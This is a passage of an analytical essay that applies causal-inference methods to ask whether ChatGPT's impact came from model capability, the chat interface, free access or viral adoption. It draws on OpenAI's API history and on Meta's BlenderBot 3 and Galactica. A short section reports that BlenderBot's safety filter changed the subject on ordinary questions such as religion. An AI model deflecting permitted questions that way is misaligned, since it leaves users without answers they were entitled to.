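# What drove the reaction to ChatGPT: capability, interface, free access or viral adoption

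## What OpenAI released and why its effects are hard to separate

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, which was trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. This allows it to answer questions, draft letters or write computer code. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) credits it with record growth for a technology product. Within six months, other companies had launched their own chatbots, well-known researchers had signed public warnings about artificial intelligence, and lawmakers and regulators in several countries had begun to address the subject.

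Much of the technology behind ChatGPT predated its launch. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Developers could already pay to use models of the same family. The launch added a chat window and free access, and a large number of users soon followed. Any of these three, or the model itself, could explain the whole reaction, and which explanation is right matters for predicting the response to a later breakthrough. If the chat window and free access caused most of the reaction, a far more capable model could be released behind a paywall and few people outside the field would notice.

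### The sequence of releases

| Date | Release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT | Models trained to follow instructions become the default in OpenAI's paid service for developers |
| During 2022 | GPT-3.5 models | A newer model family reaches developers through the same service |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model, trained further for dialogue, in a free public chat window |
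| 7 February 2023 | The new Bing | Microsoft adds a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, at first with a waitlist |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A more capable model, at first for paying ChatGPT subscribers and for developers on a waitlist |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 lie 104 days apart.

Developers reached the earlier models through an API (application programming interface), a paid service that takes text from a developer's software and returns the model's continuation. The service included the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts. Tens of thousands of developers were already on the platform when OpenAI removed its waitlist for supported countries on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

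GPT-3, the model behind the service at that time, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so users had to write careful prompts to get useful work out of it. OpenAI built InstructGPT to fix this. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write examples of good answers and rank several of the model's outputs from best to worst. A second model learns from those rankings to predict which answers people would prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Human raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

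OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT but on different data. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data converted to dialogue. The model was therefore closely related but not identical to what developers had been using. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before the launch, AIwire (2022) reported, so the public learned of the model family and the product on the same day.

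### Four components and five outcomes

Four factors could each have driven the reaction to ChatGPT. *Capability* is what the model can do when a competent user prompts it, whatever product it is part of. *Interface* is how people use the model, in this case through a chat window that keeps the conversation and requires no prompting skill. *Free access* means the general public can use it without paying or joining a waitlist. *Viral adoption* is growth in which existing users, and the news about them, bring in new users.

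RLHF can be counted as a change in capability or a change in interface. OpenAI said that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting, and this training took less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. By the definitions above, an ability that a skilled prompter could already use is old capability, and making it available to everyone else is a change of interface. Some improvements are harder to classify this way. Raters still preferred InstructGPT when OpenAI added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to put it into an instruction-following mode, and InstructGPT made up facts less often, which helps experts as much as beginners. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about ChatGPT and still give capability very different amounts of credit, because they classify RLHF differently.

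"The reaction" also combines several outcomes: adoption (how many people use the product, and how soon), public attention and attitudes, the conduct of rival firms, expert opinion, and government action. A single explanation for all five would probably mislead, because the people behind each outcome had already seen different parts of the package. A machine-learning researcher who had used the API models for months had less to learn about capability from ChatGPT. An executive at a rival firm might know the technology well and learn from ChatGPT mainly that the public wanted it. A student who wanted an essay written needed a model good enough to write it, an interface to type into, and free access.

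VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) make the general point in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* that a difference in how people receive a treatment can matter for one outcome but not another. A monthly fee, for example, might have greatly reduced ChatGPT's adoption without changing any researcher's forecast. The outcomes also affect one another, because rival firms and governments respond partly to adoption, and newspapers respond to all of these developments.

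### What a before-and-after comparison measures

In statistics, a *treatment* is any action or change whose effect researchers want to know, such as a drug, a law or a product launch. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) writes the effect on one individual as Y₁ − Y₀, the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it, and the effect on a population as the average of that difference. Only one of the two outcomes happens to a given person at a given time. Researchers have to estimate the other, called the *counterfactual*, from something they can observe, usually a control group.

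ChatGPT has no good control group, because even people in countries where OpenAI did not offer it could read the news about it. The usual substitute is to use the weeks before the launch as an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. If nothing else changed, the difference between before and after is the effect of the launch as a whole. When several changes arrive together, so that a before-and-after comparison measures only their joint effect, they form a *bundled treatment*.

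Political scientists have had the same problem when studying local government. They often measure a policy's effect by comparing towns just above a population threshold, where the policy applies, with towns just below it. Eggers and colleagues (2017) found that in France, Italy and Germany, the same threshold often determines several policies. Even if the towns on either side are comparable, the difference between them can't be attributed to any one policy. Political scientists usually call this a "compound treatment".

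VanderWeele and Hernan start from a related case, a single treatment that comes in several versions. Patients all undergo "surgery", but their results may depend on which of three surgeons operates. One remedy is to count each surgeon's operation as a separate treatment, which requires data on who operated on whom. Another is to accept the average over all surgeons, which may be the right quantity anyway for a patient who can't choose the surgeon. However, *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) points out that an effect estimated over a mix of versions applies only to settings with the same mix.

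The overall effect of ChatGPT's launch is a meaningful quantity, and it may be enough for a historian. But it predicts the response to another launch only if that launch combines the same model, chat interface and price.

The choice of baseline date also changes what the comparison measures. Y(c, i, f) is some outcome, where c, i and f are 1 if GPT-3.5-level capability, a chat interface and free access, respectively, are present, and 0 if they are absent. The outcome with ChatGPT is Y(1, 1, 1). Comparing it with the time before GPT-3.5 estimates Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(0, 0, 0). Comparing it with October 2022, when developers already had GPT-3.5 models, estimates something closer to Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 0, 0). The second difference excludes the effect capability has alone but includes the effect it has in combination with a free chat interface, which may be most of the total effect of capability.

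### Eight combinations, and few of them observed

Capability, interface and free access are the components a developer can switch on or off, which gives eight possible combinations.

| Capability | Chat interface | Free access | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | The time before GPT-3.5 |
| yes | no | no | GPT-3.5 models in the API, 2022 |
| no | yes | no | No prominent case |
| no | no | yes | Free web demonstrations of weaker text generators |
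| no | yes | yes | Free public chatbots of 2022 with weaker models |
| yes | no | yes | No close case in 2022 |
| yes | yes | no | GPT-4 for paying ChatGPT subscribers, March 2023 |
| yes | yes | yes | ChatGPT |

Fully describing the effects of the three components requires all eight rows, because there are eight unknown numbers: a baseline, an effect for each component alone, an extra effect for each of the three pairs, and one more for all three together. These extra effects are called *interactions*, which occur when the effect of one component depends on whether another is present.

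The table lacks some of the comparisons needed to separate the effects of capability, free access and interface. Isolating the effect of capability requires comparing ChatGPT with free chatbots on weaker models. For free access, the comparison is with a strong chatbot that people had to pay for. For the interface, it is with a strong model that was free to the general public but had no chat window, and nothing in 2022 fits that description well. The Playground comes closest, but it was part of a paid service for developers. The evidence for claims about the chat window's contribution is therefore weaker than the evidence for claims about the model's.

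The filled rows are also rough matches. The companies differed, as did the publicity they could count on. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5, so "yes" in the first column covers a range of capability. Release dates differed too. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) cites VanderWeele's proposal to count different starting times as versions of a treatment, which applies here. The public had already had a free chatbot for three months when GPT-4 came out, so GPT-4's paywall kept people from an upgrade rather than from their first use of a chatbot.

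### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

Even if the table were complete, the question "how much of the reaction was due to each component?" might still have no sensible answer. A small example with invented numbers shows why. It has only two components because it counts the free chat window as one.

- With neither component, the product gains no users.
- A capable model without the free chat window gains 1 million.
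- A free chat window with a weak model gains 1 million.
- Both together gain 100 million.

Without capability, the full product would lose 99 million of its 100 million users, so capability accounts for 99% of adoption. Removing the free chat window would also lose 99 million, so the window accounts for 99% too. The two shares sum to 198% because both calculations count the 98 million users who would not have come if either component were missing.

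Epidemiologists have long known that the shares of cases attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so 75% of its cases are attributable to smoking. Without drinking, it would fall to 4, so 67% are attributable to drinking. Some cases needed both causes and count towards both. Rothman and Greenland add that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit.

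They also explain how sensible observers reach opposite conclusions. Certain strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one turn yellow and calls the trait genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, calls it dietary. Each credits the factor that varied on their own farm. People disagree about ChatGPT for the same reason. For a developer who had already worked with GPT-3.5 models earlier in 2022, capability barely changed in November, so the chat window looks like the cause. Someone who had tried the weaker free chatbots that summer had already seen a similar window at a similar price, and will credit the model.

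The Shapley value is a standard way to make the shares add up. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which several players produce something jointly (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). The method adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each player raises the total. In the example, capability adds 1 million if it comes first and 99 million if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (1 + 99) / 2 = 50 million. The free chat window gets 50 million by the same calculation, and together they make 100 million.

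*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which concerns financial forecasts, recommends the Shapley value because the credit each changed input receives otherwise depends on the arbitrary order in which an analyst switches the inputs. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies: the values sum to the total, players who contribute equally get equal values, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the values for two separate games add up when the games are combined.

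For prediction, though, Shapley values omit the most important information, which is whether the components interact. If the invented numbers were changed so that each component alone brought 50 million users and both together still brought 100 million, the components would no longer interact, but the Shapley values would still be 50 million each. A release without the free chat window would then gain 50 million users, compared with 1 million under the original numbers. With three components, the method also requires all eight rows of the table above, including the ones nobody has observed.

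It may therefore be impossible to divide the reaction into separate shares for each component that add up to the whole. We can still ask what would happen without a given component, even when components interact, but the answer depends on which others are present. Removing capability reduces the number of users by 99 million if the free chat window is there and by 1 million if it isn't. Rothman and Greenland state the general rule that the strength of a cause depends on how common its complements are. Once free chat windows are everywhere, a new model's capability can seem to have caused a reaction alone because the other components are already in place.

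### Why viral adoption is a different kind of component

OpenAI could decide to build a chat window and charge nothing for it, but it could not control whether millions of people would post their conversations online. Viral adoption is a *mediator*, meaning that capability, interface and free access cause it and have effects through it. These three factors brought in the first users, those users and the press brought in more, and the size of the crowd then impressed rivals and governments. Capability and viral adoption are therefore better understood as steps in one process than as competing causes.

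The mediator also makes a large interaction between the other components more plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100,000 people find a product by themselves and that every user, including those who join later, brings in r more on average. The total is 100,000 × (1 + r + r² + …), which equals 100,000 / (1 − r) as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.9 the product gets 1 million users, and with r = 0.999 it gets 100 million, so an 11% increase in how readily people recommend it produces a hundredfold increase in users. (At r = 1 or more, growth stops only when there are no new people left to bring in.) The capable model and the free window could therefore produce the jump from 1 million to 100 million in the earlier example by each making people somewhat more likely to recommend the product, without any dramatic synergy inside the product.

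Viral growth is partly adoption itself, so asking how much of adoption it explains is nearly circular. For the other outcomes, it is a proper intermediate step, or mediator. For example, it is meaningful, though hard, to ask whether legislators would have cared about the same chatbot with 50,000 users. Moreno-Betancur (2020) reviews the standard ways of defining effects that pass through a mediator. She considers it unrealistic to hold the mediator at one level for everybody. The main alternative assumes that the treatment separates into parts that each act along their own path, which she considers rarely justified. In ChatGPT's case, the obvious way to limit the number of users would have been a waitlist, which would also have removed free access.

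Viral adoption also limits what experiments on individuals can establish. The usual framework, as VanderWeele and Hernan set out, assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment other people receive. Viral adoption violates that assumption. A researcher could give a free chat window to half of a random sample and a bare API to the other half, and would learn a lot about usability and opinions. But the study would miss the part of the reaction that came from everybody else having ChatGPT at the same time, which happened only once and to whole societies.

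### Later events inside the same window

Everything so far assumes that nothing else happened between "before" and "after". For ChatGPT, that holds for about ten weeks. The new Bing followed after 69 days, GPT-4 came 35 days after Bing, and eight days later the signatories of an open letter asked for a pause in training more powerful systems. Another public statement about the risk of extinction from AI appeared at the end of May 2023. Comparing a survey from mid-2023 with one from 2022 therefore measures the combined effect of ChatGPT, Bing, GPT-4 and the experts' warnings.

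*Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, is the most useful treatment of this problem. It examines studies in which an event, such as a terrorist attack, happens during a survey's fieldwork, so that researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. The comparison is valid only if the interview date affects the answers only through the event, and if the people interviewed early and late are otherwise alike. The paper distinguishes *collateral events*, which are reactions to the event, from *simultaneous events*, which would have happened anyway. With collateral events, researchers can still estimate the combined effect of the event and its aftermath. Simultaneous events are a worse problem because part of the measured change then has nothing to do with the event under study. The paper's example of a simultaneous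 event is the Bastille Day celebrations in Nice, during which the 2016 attack took place.

The events of early 2023 are hard to classify as either consequences of ChatGPT or separate developments that happened around the same time. GPT-4 looks like a separate development because OpenAI was already working on it when it released ChatGPT, but the attention GPT-4 got surely owed something to ChatGPT. The warnings look more like consequences of ChatGPT, but the March letter used GPT-4 as its benchmark. Attributing the whole change between 2022 and mid-2023 to ChatGPT means treating all of these events as its consequences. That is defensible for a broad question about the episode, but wrong for a question about the effect of the chat interface.

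The overlap matters less for outcomes that can be dated precisely. Sign-ups and web searches leave daily records, and the ten weeks before Bing are long enough to show ChatGPT's effect on them. An annual survey can't separate the events unless its fieldwork fell in December or January. Laws take months or years to write, so nearly every government measure came after all of these events, and the reasons officials gave are better evidence than the timing.

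A survey that was already under way when ChatGPT was released may not isolate its effect either. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, a preprint, reports more than 45 million placebo tests on survey data from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. Standard methods produced false positives at more than twice the conventional 5% rate. A shift of a few points in opinion between interviews before and after 30 November 2022 would therefore be weak evidence that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind.

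## GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's API before ChatGPT

For most of 2022, GPT-3.5 was available only through OpenAI's paid API, and the reaction outside the industry was small. On 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch, Ben Winters, a lawyer at the American privacy group EPIC, wrote in *The Playground is Open* (2022) that OpenAI had opened its Playground and chat functions to the general public the week before. The Playground had already been open to anyone in a supported country for more than a year.

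If the API models were much weaker than ChatGPT, this quiet year does not show how much capability mattered on its own, because the capability was not the same. And if OpenAI did not let developers build a general chatbot, the lack of one is weak evidence of what developers or the public wanted.

### Who could use the models

The API began as a private beta in June 2020. By March 2021 it served more than 300 applications and produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Businesses used it to search news archives, summarise customer feedback and write dialogue for characters in interactive stories. So the model found a market without a consumer product, but most people who saw its output would have seen it in another company's product.

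Customers paid by the token, a fragment of a word; 1,000 tokens make about 750 words. A form that OpenAI used to review applications listed davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, at $100 for just under 1.7 million tokens, or about 6 cents per 1,000. OpenAI cut that price by 66% on 1 September 2022 (Thompson, 2022, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*), to about 2 cents, so a 500-word answer cost little more than a cent. For a curious individual, the price was probably a smaller obstacle than finding the page and working out what to type.

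Offering the model to other people was harder. Tingiris (2021) warned in the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3* that OpenAI had to review and approve every application before it went live, and that developers could only find out whether an idea was acceptable by submitting it. OpenAI also required safety measures, such as rate limits, identity checks or human review of the output. Anyone with an account could therefore talk to a GPT-3.5 model in the Playground, but needed OpenAI's permission to offer the same kind of conversation on a public website.

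### Which models developers had

Developers had two GPT-3.5 models for general writing before ChatGPT. The first, text-davinci-002, arrived early in 2022. Thompson dates it to 27 January, the day of the InstructGPT announcement, but OpenAI's later list of its models includes an older text-davinci-001, built on GPT-3, so text-davinci-002 may have come somewhat later. The second model, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. In an email to developers, OpenAI promised better writing, better handling of complex instructions and better long texts.

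| Model | When developers got it | Last stage of training | Price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Early 2022 | Imitation of good answers | About 6 cents, then 2 cents from September 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | RLHF | 2 cents |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, the first ChatGPT model in the API | 1 March 2023 | Further tuning for chat | 0.2 cents |

The difference in training matters for the claim that nothing was new. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model outputs that raters had given top marks, but it used the full RLHF procedure for text-davinci-003. Developers had used GPT-3.5 for most of the year, but they had the version with full RLHF for only two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public. OpenAI added a ChatGPT model to the API three months later.

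Even attentive users could not tell which of these models ChatGPT was closest to. *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* (Leong, 2022) started a discussion of the launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers follow AI closely. One commenter treated ChatGPT as effectively text-davinci-003. Another found the label "text-davinci-002-render" in the data his browser was sending. The first then guessed that OpenAI might have applied reinforcement learning on top of the older model, and said he was no longer sure.

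### How much capability changed

The people who built ChatGPT have said that its capabilities were mostly not new. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for the *MIT Technology Review* article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the ChatGPT team, said that raw capabilities "as assessed by standard benchmarks" did not differ substantially between the models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for making models do what users want, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

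Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same explanation in March 2023. "It wasn't the underlying model that mattered", he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He credited usability, meaning both RLHF and the interface. With RLHF, he said, users more often get what they want on the first try.

Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, agreed that OpenAI had only "tuned the training process a bit", but he also told Heaven that the conversational data the team added had a big positive impact.

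Fedus and Schulman can both be right, because benchmarks leave out much of what the conversational data would have improved. A typical benchmark consists of complete, clearly worded questions, with a single answer scored for each. It doesn't measure whether a model asks what the user meant or repairs its answer after a complaint. OpenAI's raters were looking for these skills. Leike said that ChatGPT was supposed to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, and Schulman said that it inferred intent more readily and let users get what they wanted by going back and forth. These skills help people who type incomplete prompts a lot, but add little for those who write precise ones.

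These accounts come from interested parties. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. OpenAI's decision to launch rested partly on that reasoning, which a large jump in capability would have undermined. However, OpenAI's staff did not call ChatGPT a breakthrough, even though a company with a sudden hit usually has more to gain from doing so.

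There are few independent measurements from the time. The commenter in Leong's discussion who had equated ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 said he had tested both API models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and that the newer one was "a bit better". He gave no scores and did not test ChatGPT itself. In the same discussion, ChatGPT did worse than the Playground on one question. A user had asked ChatGPT about an obscure martial art he practised, and it replied that it had no information. Another user asked the Playground the same question and got a full paragraph, which the practitioner thought was good. The paragraph was vague enough that the model could have made up much of it, so ChatGPT's reply may have been more honest. Either way, OpenAI's extra training had changed which questions the model would answer, and a skilled user might not have seen that as a gain in capability.

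For people who could already write good prompts, capability probably improved only a little at the end of November 2022. Text-davinci-003 was modestly better than text-davinci-002, and ChatGPT was little better than text-davinci-003 except in conversation. The improvement for beginners was probably much larger, though Altman and his colleagues gave no measurement of it, such as how often first-time users got a usable answer from each model. Most of the improvement for beginners counts as interface under the definitions used here. If capability in the narrower sense had been enough to set off the reaction, at least some of the reaction should have come in the spring or summer of 2022.

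### Why no developer built ChatGPT first

According to *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview*, an interviewer asked Altman on 19 January 2023 why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. Altman said he didn't know. In the version printed in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that OpenAI had had the model in the API for "10 months or something" and that he had expected someone else to build the product. He believed people wanted to use these models through dialogue. OpenAI kept encouraging developers to build a dialogue product, "and people wouldn't quite do it", so it eventually built one itself.

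On this account, thousands of developers overlooked the opportunity to build a chat window. A reader of the transcript objected that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If so, many developers may have seen the opportunity but been unable to take it.

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum support the objection. In the thread *Safety guidance*, an OpenAI staff member told a developer that "open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case", and explained that "open-ended" meant able to discuss any and all topics, a description that fits ChatGPT. The developer then quoted the written guidelines, which were slightly less strict. OpenAI occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation, but it did not encourage them and required "extremely strong controls" on topics. It did not allow flirtatious or romantic chatbots. An answer in another thread, *Is it allowed if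 I use the API*, ruled out open-ended conversational AI because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice.

OpenAI enforced these rules. In 2020 Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, launched Project December, a public website with a GPT-3 chatbot where visitors could also design their own. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the service or lose access to the model, the news site Futurism reported. He would have had to stop users from making their own chatbots, filter sensitive topics and monitor conversations, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI can revive the dead*. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another developer complained that a rule change had disqualified his product halfway through development. That risk would have deterred other developers from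 applying.

One developer wrote in the thread *using GPT-3?* that OpenAI had approved his open-ended friendship bot despite the ban, after he wrote fixed replies for certain topics and made offensive output very rare. He found the conversations enjoyable only about 55% of the time, mainly because the bot forgot what he had said roughly five sentences earlier. Some early chatbots might therefore have failed even if OpenAI had allowed them.

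The timing of the rules is a bigger problem for the objection, because Altman was talking about 2022. The forum posts are undated, but several refer to "use case guidelines", a name that OpenAI dropped on 15 November 2021, according to the list of past changes in its *Usage policies* (2025). Those posts probably describe the rules for GPT-3, before any GPT-3.5 model was available. OpenAI reorganised the rules in March 2022 under the name "App Review" and again in June. *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?* mentions the app review guidelines, and a developer in it thought that all chatbots counted as "high risk". That suggests the rules were still strict in 2022, but it is one developer's impression, and the list of changes does not include the wording of the 2022 rules.

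Until 25 October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application, and until 9 November they had to register it. They could therefore launch a chatbot without approval during the 36 days before ChatGPT's release, and without registering it during the last 21. The chatbot still had to comply with OpenAI's policies. Developers who discussed the change in *New Open AI App Review Process* took it to mean that they could launch after assessing their own compliance, but might lose their investment if OpenAI later decided that they had broken a rule.

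The objection largely holds. For nearly all of Altman's ten months, developers needed OpenAI's approval to offer something like ChatGPT, under rules that had recently come close to forbidding such products. The lack of permission explains a good part of the quiet. Altman may still be right that OpenAI encouraged developers to build dialogue products, since it approved chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer support.

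Even without the rules, developers would have faced two other obstacles, the first of which was money. The API did not store conversations, so a chatbot's software had to resend the whole exchange with every new message. If each question and its answer come to 200 tokens, ten rounds use 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens, which cost 22 cents at the price of text-davinci-003. A free service with a million such conversations a day would have cost its developer $220,000 a day. Thompson notes that Altman put OpenAI's own cost at single-digit cents per chat. With Microsoft's backing, OpenAI could afford to give the product away, which few of its customers could do.

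People who knew the technology, including some at OpenAI, also underestimated the product. Willison (2025) quotes a report in *Forbes* that OpenAI shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, and returned to it in November only after those tools failed to catch on internally. "None of us were that enamored by it", said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. This fits poorly with Altman's account that OpenAI was sure about dialogue and was waiting for others to act. OpenAI nearly didn't release its chat interface, even though its staff already had it and needed nobody's permission.

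A commenter on the transcript of Altman's interview wrote that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had trained an "extremely similar" conversational agent long before ChatGPT and used it for research, with almost no publicity. He attributed the excitement about ChatGPT to OpenAI releasing it to anyone, at its own expense. If he was right about the similarity, Anthropic's system had the capability and the chat interface but not the public access. The comparison is a limited test, because outsiders could hardly react to a system they did not know existed.

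### How people who knew the models reacted

If capability drove the reaction, people who had used the API models should have been less impressed than everyone else, and their forecasts about AI should have changed little. Leong raised almost exactly this issue in a discussion that began five days after the launch. "Timelines" in its title means forecasts of when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as matching humans across most kinds of mental work.

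Leong answered that his own estimate had hardly changed, because he had seen other language models, but that ChatGPT made the case for a short timeline "feel a lot more real". As Peter Wildeford understood it, GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, especially after InstructGPT, and had just taken "more intentional wrangling". He saw ChatGPT mainly as a more accessible interface. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, agreed and thought the key difference was the amount of public attention.

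Miller's forecast for AGI had not changed much either. But he now expected narrower AI systems to transform parts of society sooner, because academics were talking about how ChatGPT would force them to rethink homework, essays and exams. He had learned this from other people's use of the technology rather than from the model's abilities, so viral adoption can change experts' minds even when they learn nothing new about capability.

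The discussion is weak evidence for anything more general, because only a handful of people took part, they chose to do so, and they wrote within ten days of the launch. The commenter who had run the TriviaQA test disagreed that only the interface had changed, arguing that if ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 counted as one release, the model had improved too. Another participant doubted that most people on the forum had timelines rather than "vibes". If she was right, an unchanged timeline means little, and Leong's remark about his feelings may be a better guide to the effect than his number.

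Familiarity with the models also made it hard for people to predict how others would react. Agarwal told Heaven that OpenAI's staff worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Leike admitted that the team did not understand what was driving ChatGPT's spread. The team could compare ChatGPT with all its earlier models, but could learn almost nothing from this about the effect of releasing it to the public.

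### Twenty-four months and five days

People often compare the API and ChatGPT by how long each took to reach a million sign-ups. Altman wrote in June 2022, as Thompson records, that GPT-3 had taken about 24 months. ChatGPT took five days, so at face value it grew about 146 times as fast.

Part of that ratio comes from OpenAI's waitlist, which limited how many developers could start during the first 17 of the 24 months. Even if all one million people had signed up in the 216 days between the waitlist's removal and Altman's statement, the API would have averaged about 4,600 sign-ups a day. ChatGPT averaged 200,000 a day, 43 times as many. The waitlist can therefore account for a factor of about three and a half at most.

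The chat window is only one possible explanation for the remaining gap. ChatGPT was also free, and its model was better than the GPT-3 models that developers used for most of those 24 months. The two products had different audiences. A company that built a writing tool on GPT-3 might have counted as one sign-up even if thousands of people used the tool, whereas each ChatGPT user needed an account. By the time ChatGPT arrived at the end of the year, free image generators had already made the public curious about AI. Offering a capable model through a developer service did not produce mass adoption by itself, but the jump could have come from the chat window, the price or both.

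## Free public chatbots that failed in 2022

Almost four months before ChatGPT, Meta released a free chatbot to the American public in a chat window. It got some bad press and kept few users. In November Meta opened a second free demo, for scientific text, and withdrew it after three days. Free access and a chat window were therefore not enough to produce a reaction like the one to ChatGPT. These systems differed from ChatGPT in much more than the capability of their models, so it is harder to say what they lacked.

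### BlenderBot 3

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a research demo. According to Meta AI (2022), users had to be adults in the United States, acknowledge that the bot could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it into making offensive ones. They chatted with it on a page much like a messaging app. The bot could search the internet and store what it learned about the user.

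BlenderBot 3's language model had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. Meta started from OPT-175B, a model it had already trained on general text, and trained it further on dialogue, much of it written by crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the chatbot with text-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 model that developers were using at the time. Human judges compared the two models' answers to questions about recent news. They rated BlenderBot 3 more current in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%, but text-davinci-002 more sensible in 57%. They rated the two about equally true and interesting.

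BlenderBot 3 looks nearly equal to text-davinci-002 here partly because the test suited it. It could look up the news, while text-davinci-002 often replied that it had heard nothing about the topic lately. In a harder test, crowdworkers asked BlenderBot 3 to help them with a task over several messages and rated 64.8% of its replies as good, so about a third of the time it failed as an assistant. Shuster and colleagues did not report a score for text-davinci-002 on this test.

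The public soon found worse failures. Meyer reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (2022) that the bot repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. It also told users that it was a Christian and a plumber, perhaps because Meta had trained it partly on datasets meant to give it a personality. Its descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ranged from "great and a very smart man" to "too creepy and manipulative".

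Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That was still nearly 300 messages in a few days, more than enough for journalists to write about.

User flags also missed most of the errors. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had crowdworkers rate a sample of the bot's replies from August to mid-November. The crowdworkers judged 6.0% nonsensical and 1.1% inappropriate, while users had flagged about 1% and 0.1%. In all, 16.9% of replies had some fault. The bot sent about 12 replies in an average conversation, so a typical user would have seen about two bad ones. Among users who were hostile or testing the bot's limits, 2.4% of replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% for other users.

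Use fell sharply after the launch. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by 8 August, or roughly 20,000 a day. Xu and colleagues' data contain 227,637 conversations up to 17 November. Even if all of them took place after 8 August, that would be only about 2,250 a day, almost 90% less. The data exclude users who unticked a box to keep their conversations private, but sharing was the default, so these users probably don't explain most of the drop. Some of the early traffic may have come from a small advertising campaign that Meta ran to attract its first users.

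The New York Times (2023) later called BlenderBot "a flop" that Meta had released "to very little notice". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Washington Post's *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. If a user brought up religion, for example, BlenderBot changed the subject, whereas ChatGPT would discuss it. A separate program checked both the user's message and BlenderBot's planned reply, and if either looked unsafe, the bot answered with something unrelated.

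BlenderBot 3's filter let some antisemitic replies through and also interrupted people who had asked ordinary questions, so the bot could seem too offensive to journalists and too evasive to other users. Calling it "boring" may still be too strong, since conversations averaged 23 messages, counting both sides. Many people who tried the bot talked to it for a while, but few seem to have come back or sent their friends to it.

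### Galactica

Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica on 17 November 2022, 13 days before ChatGPT's release. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) had presented the model as a "new interface for science" that could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. The largest version had 120 billion parameters, and 83% of its training text came from scientific papers.

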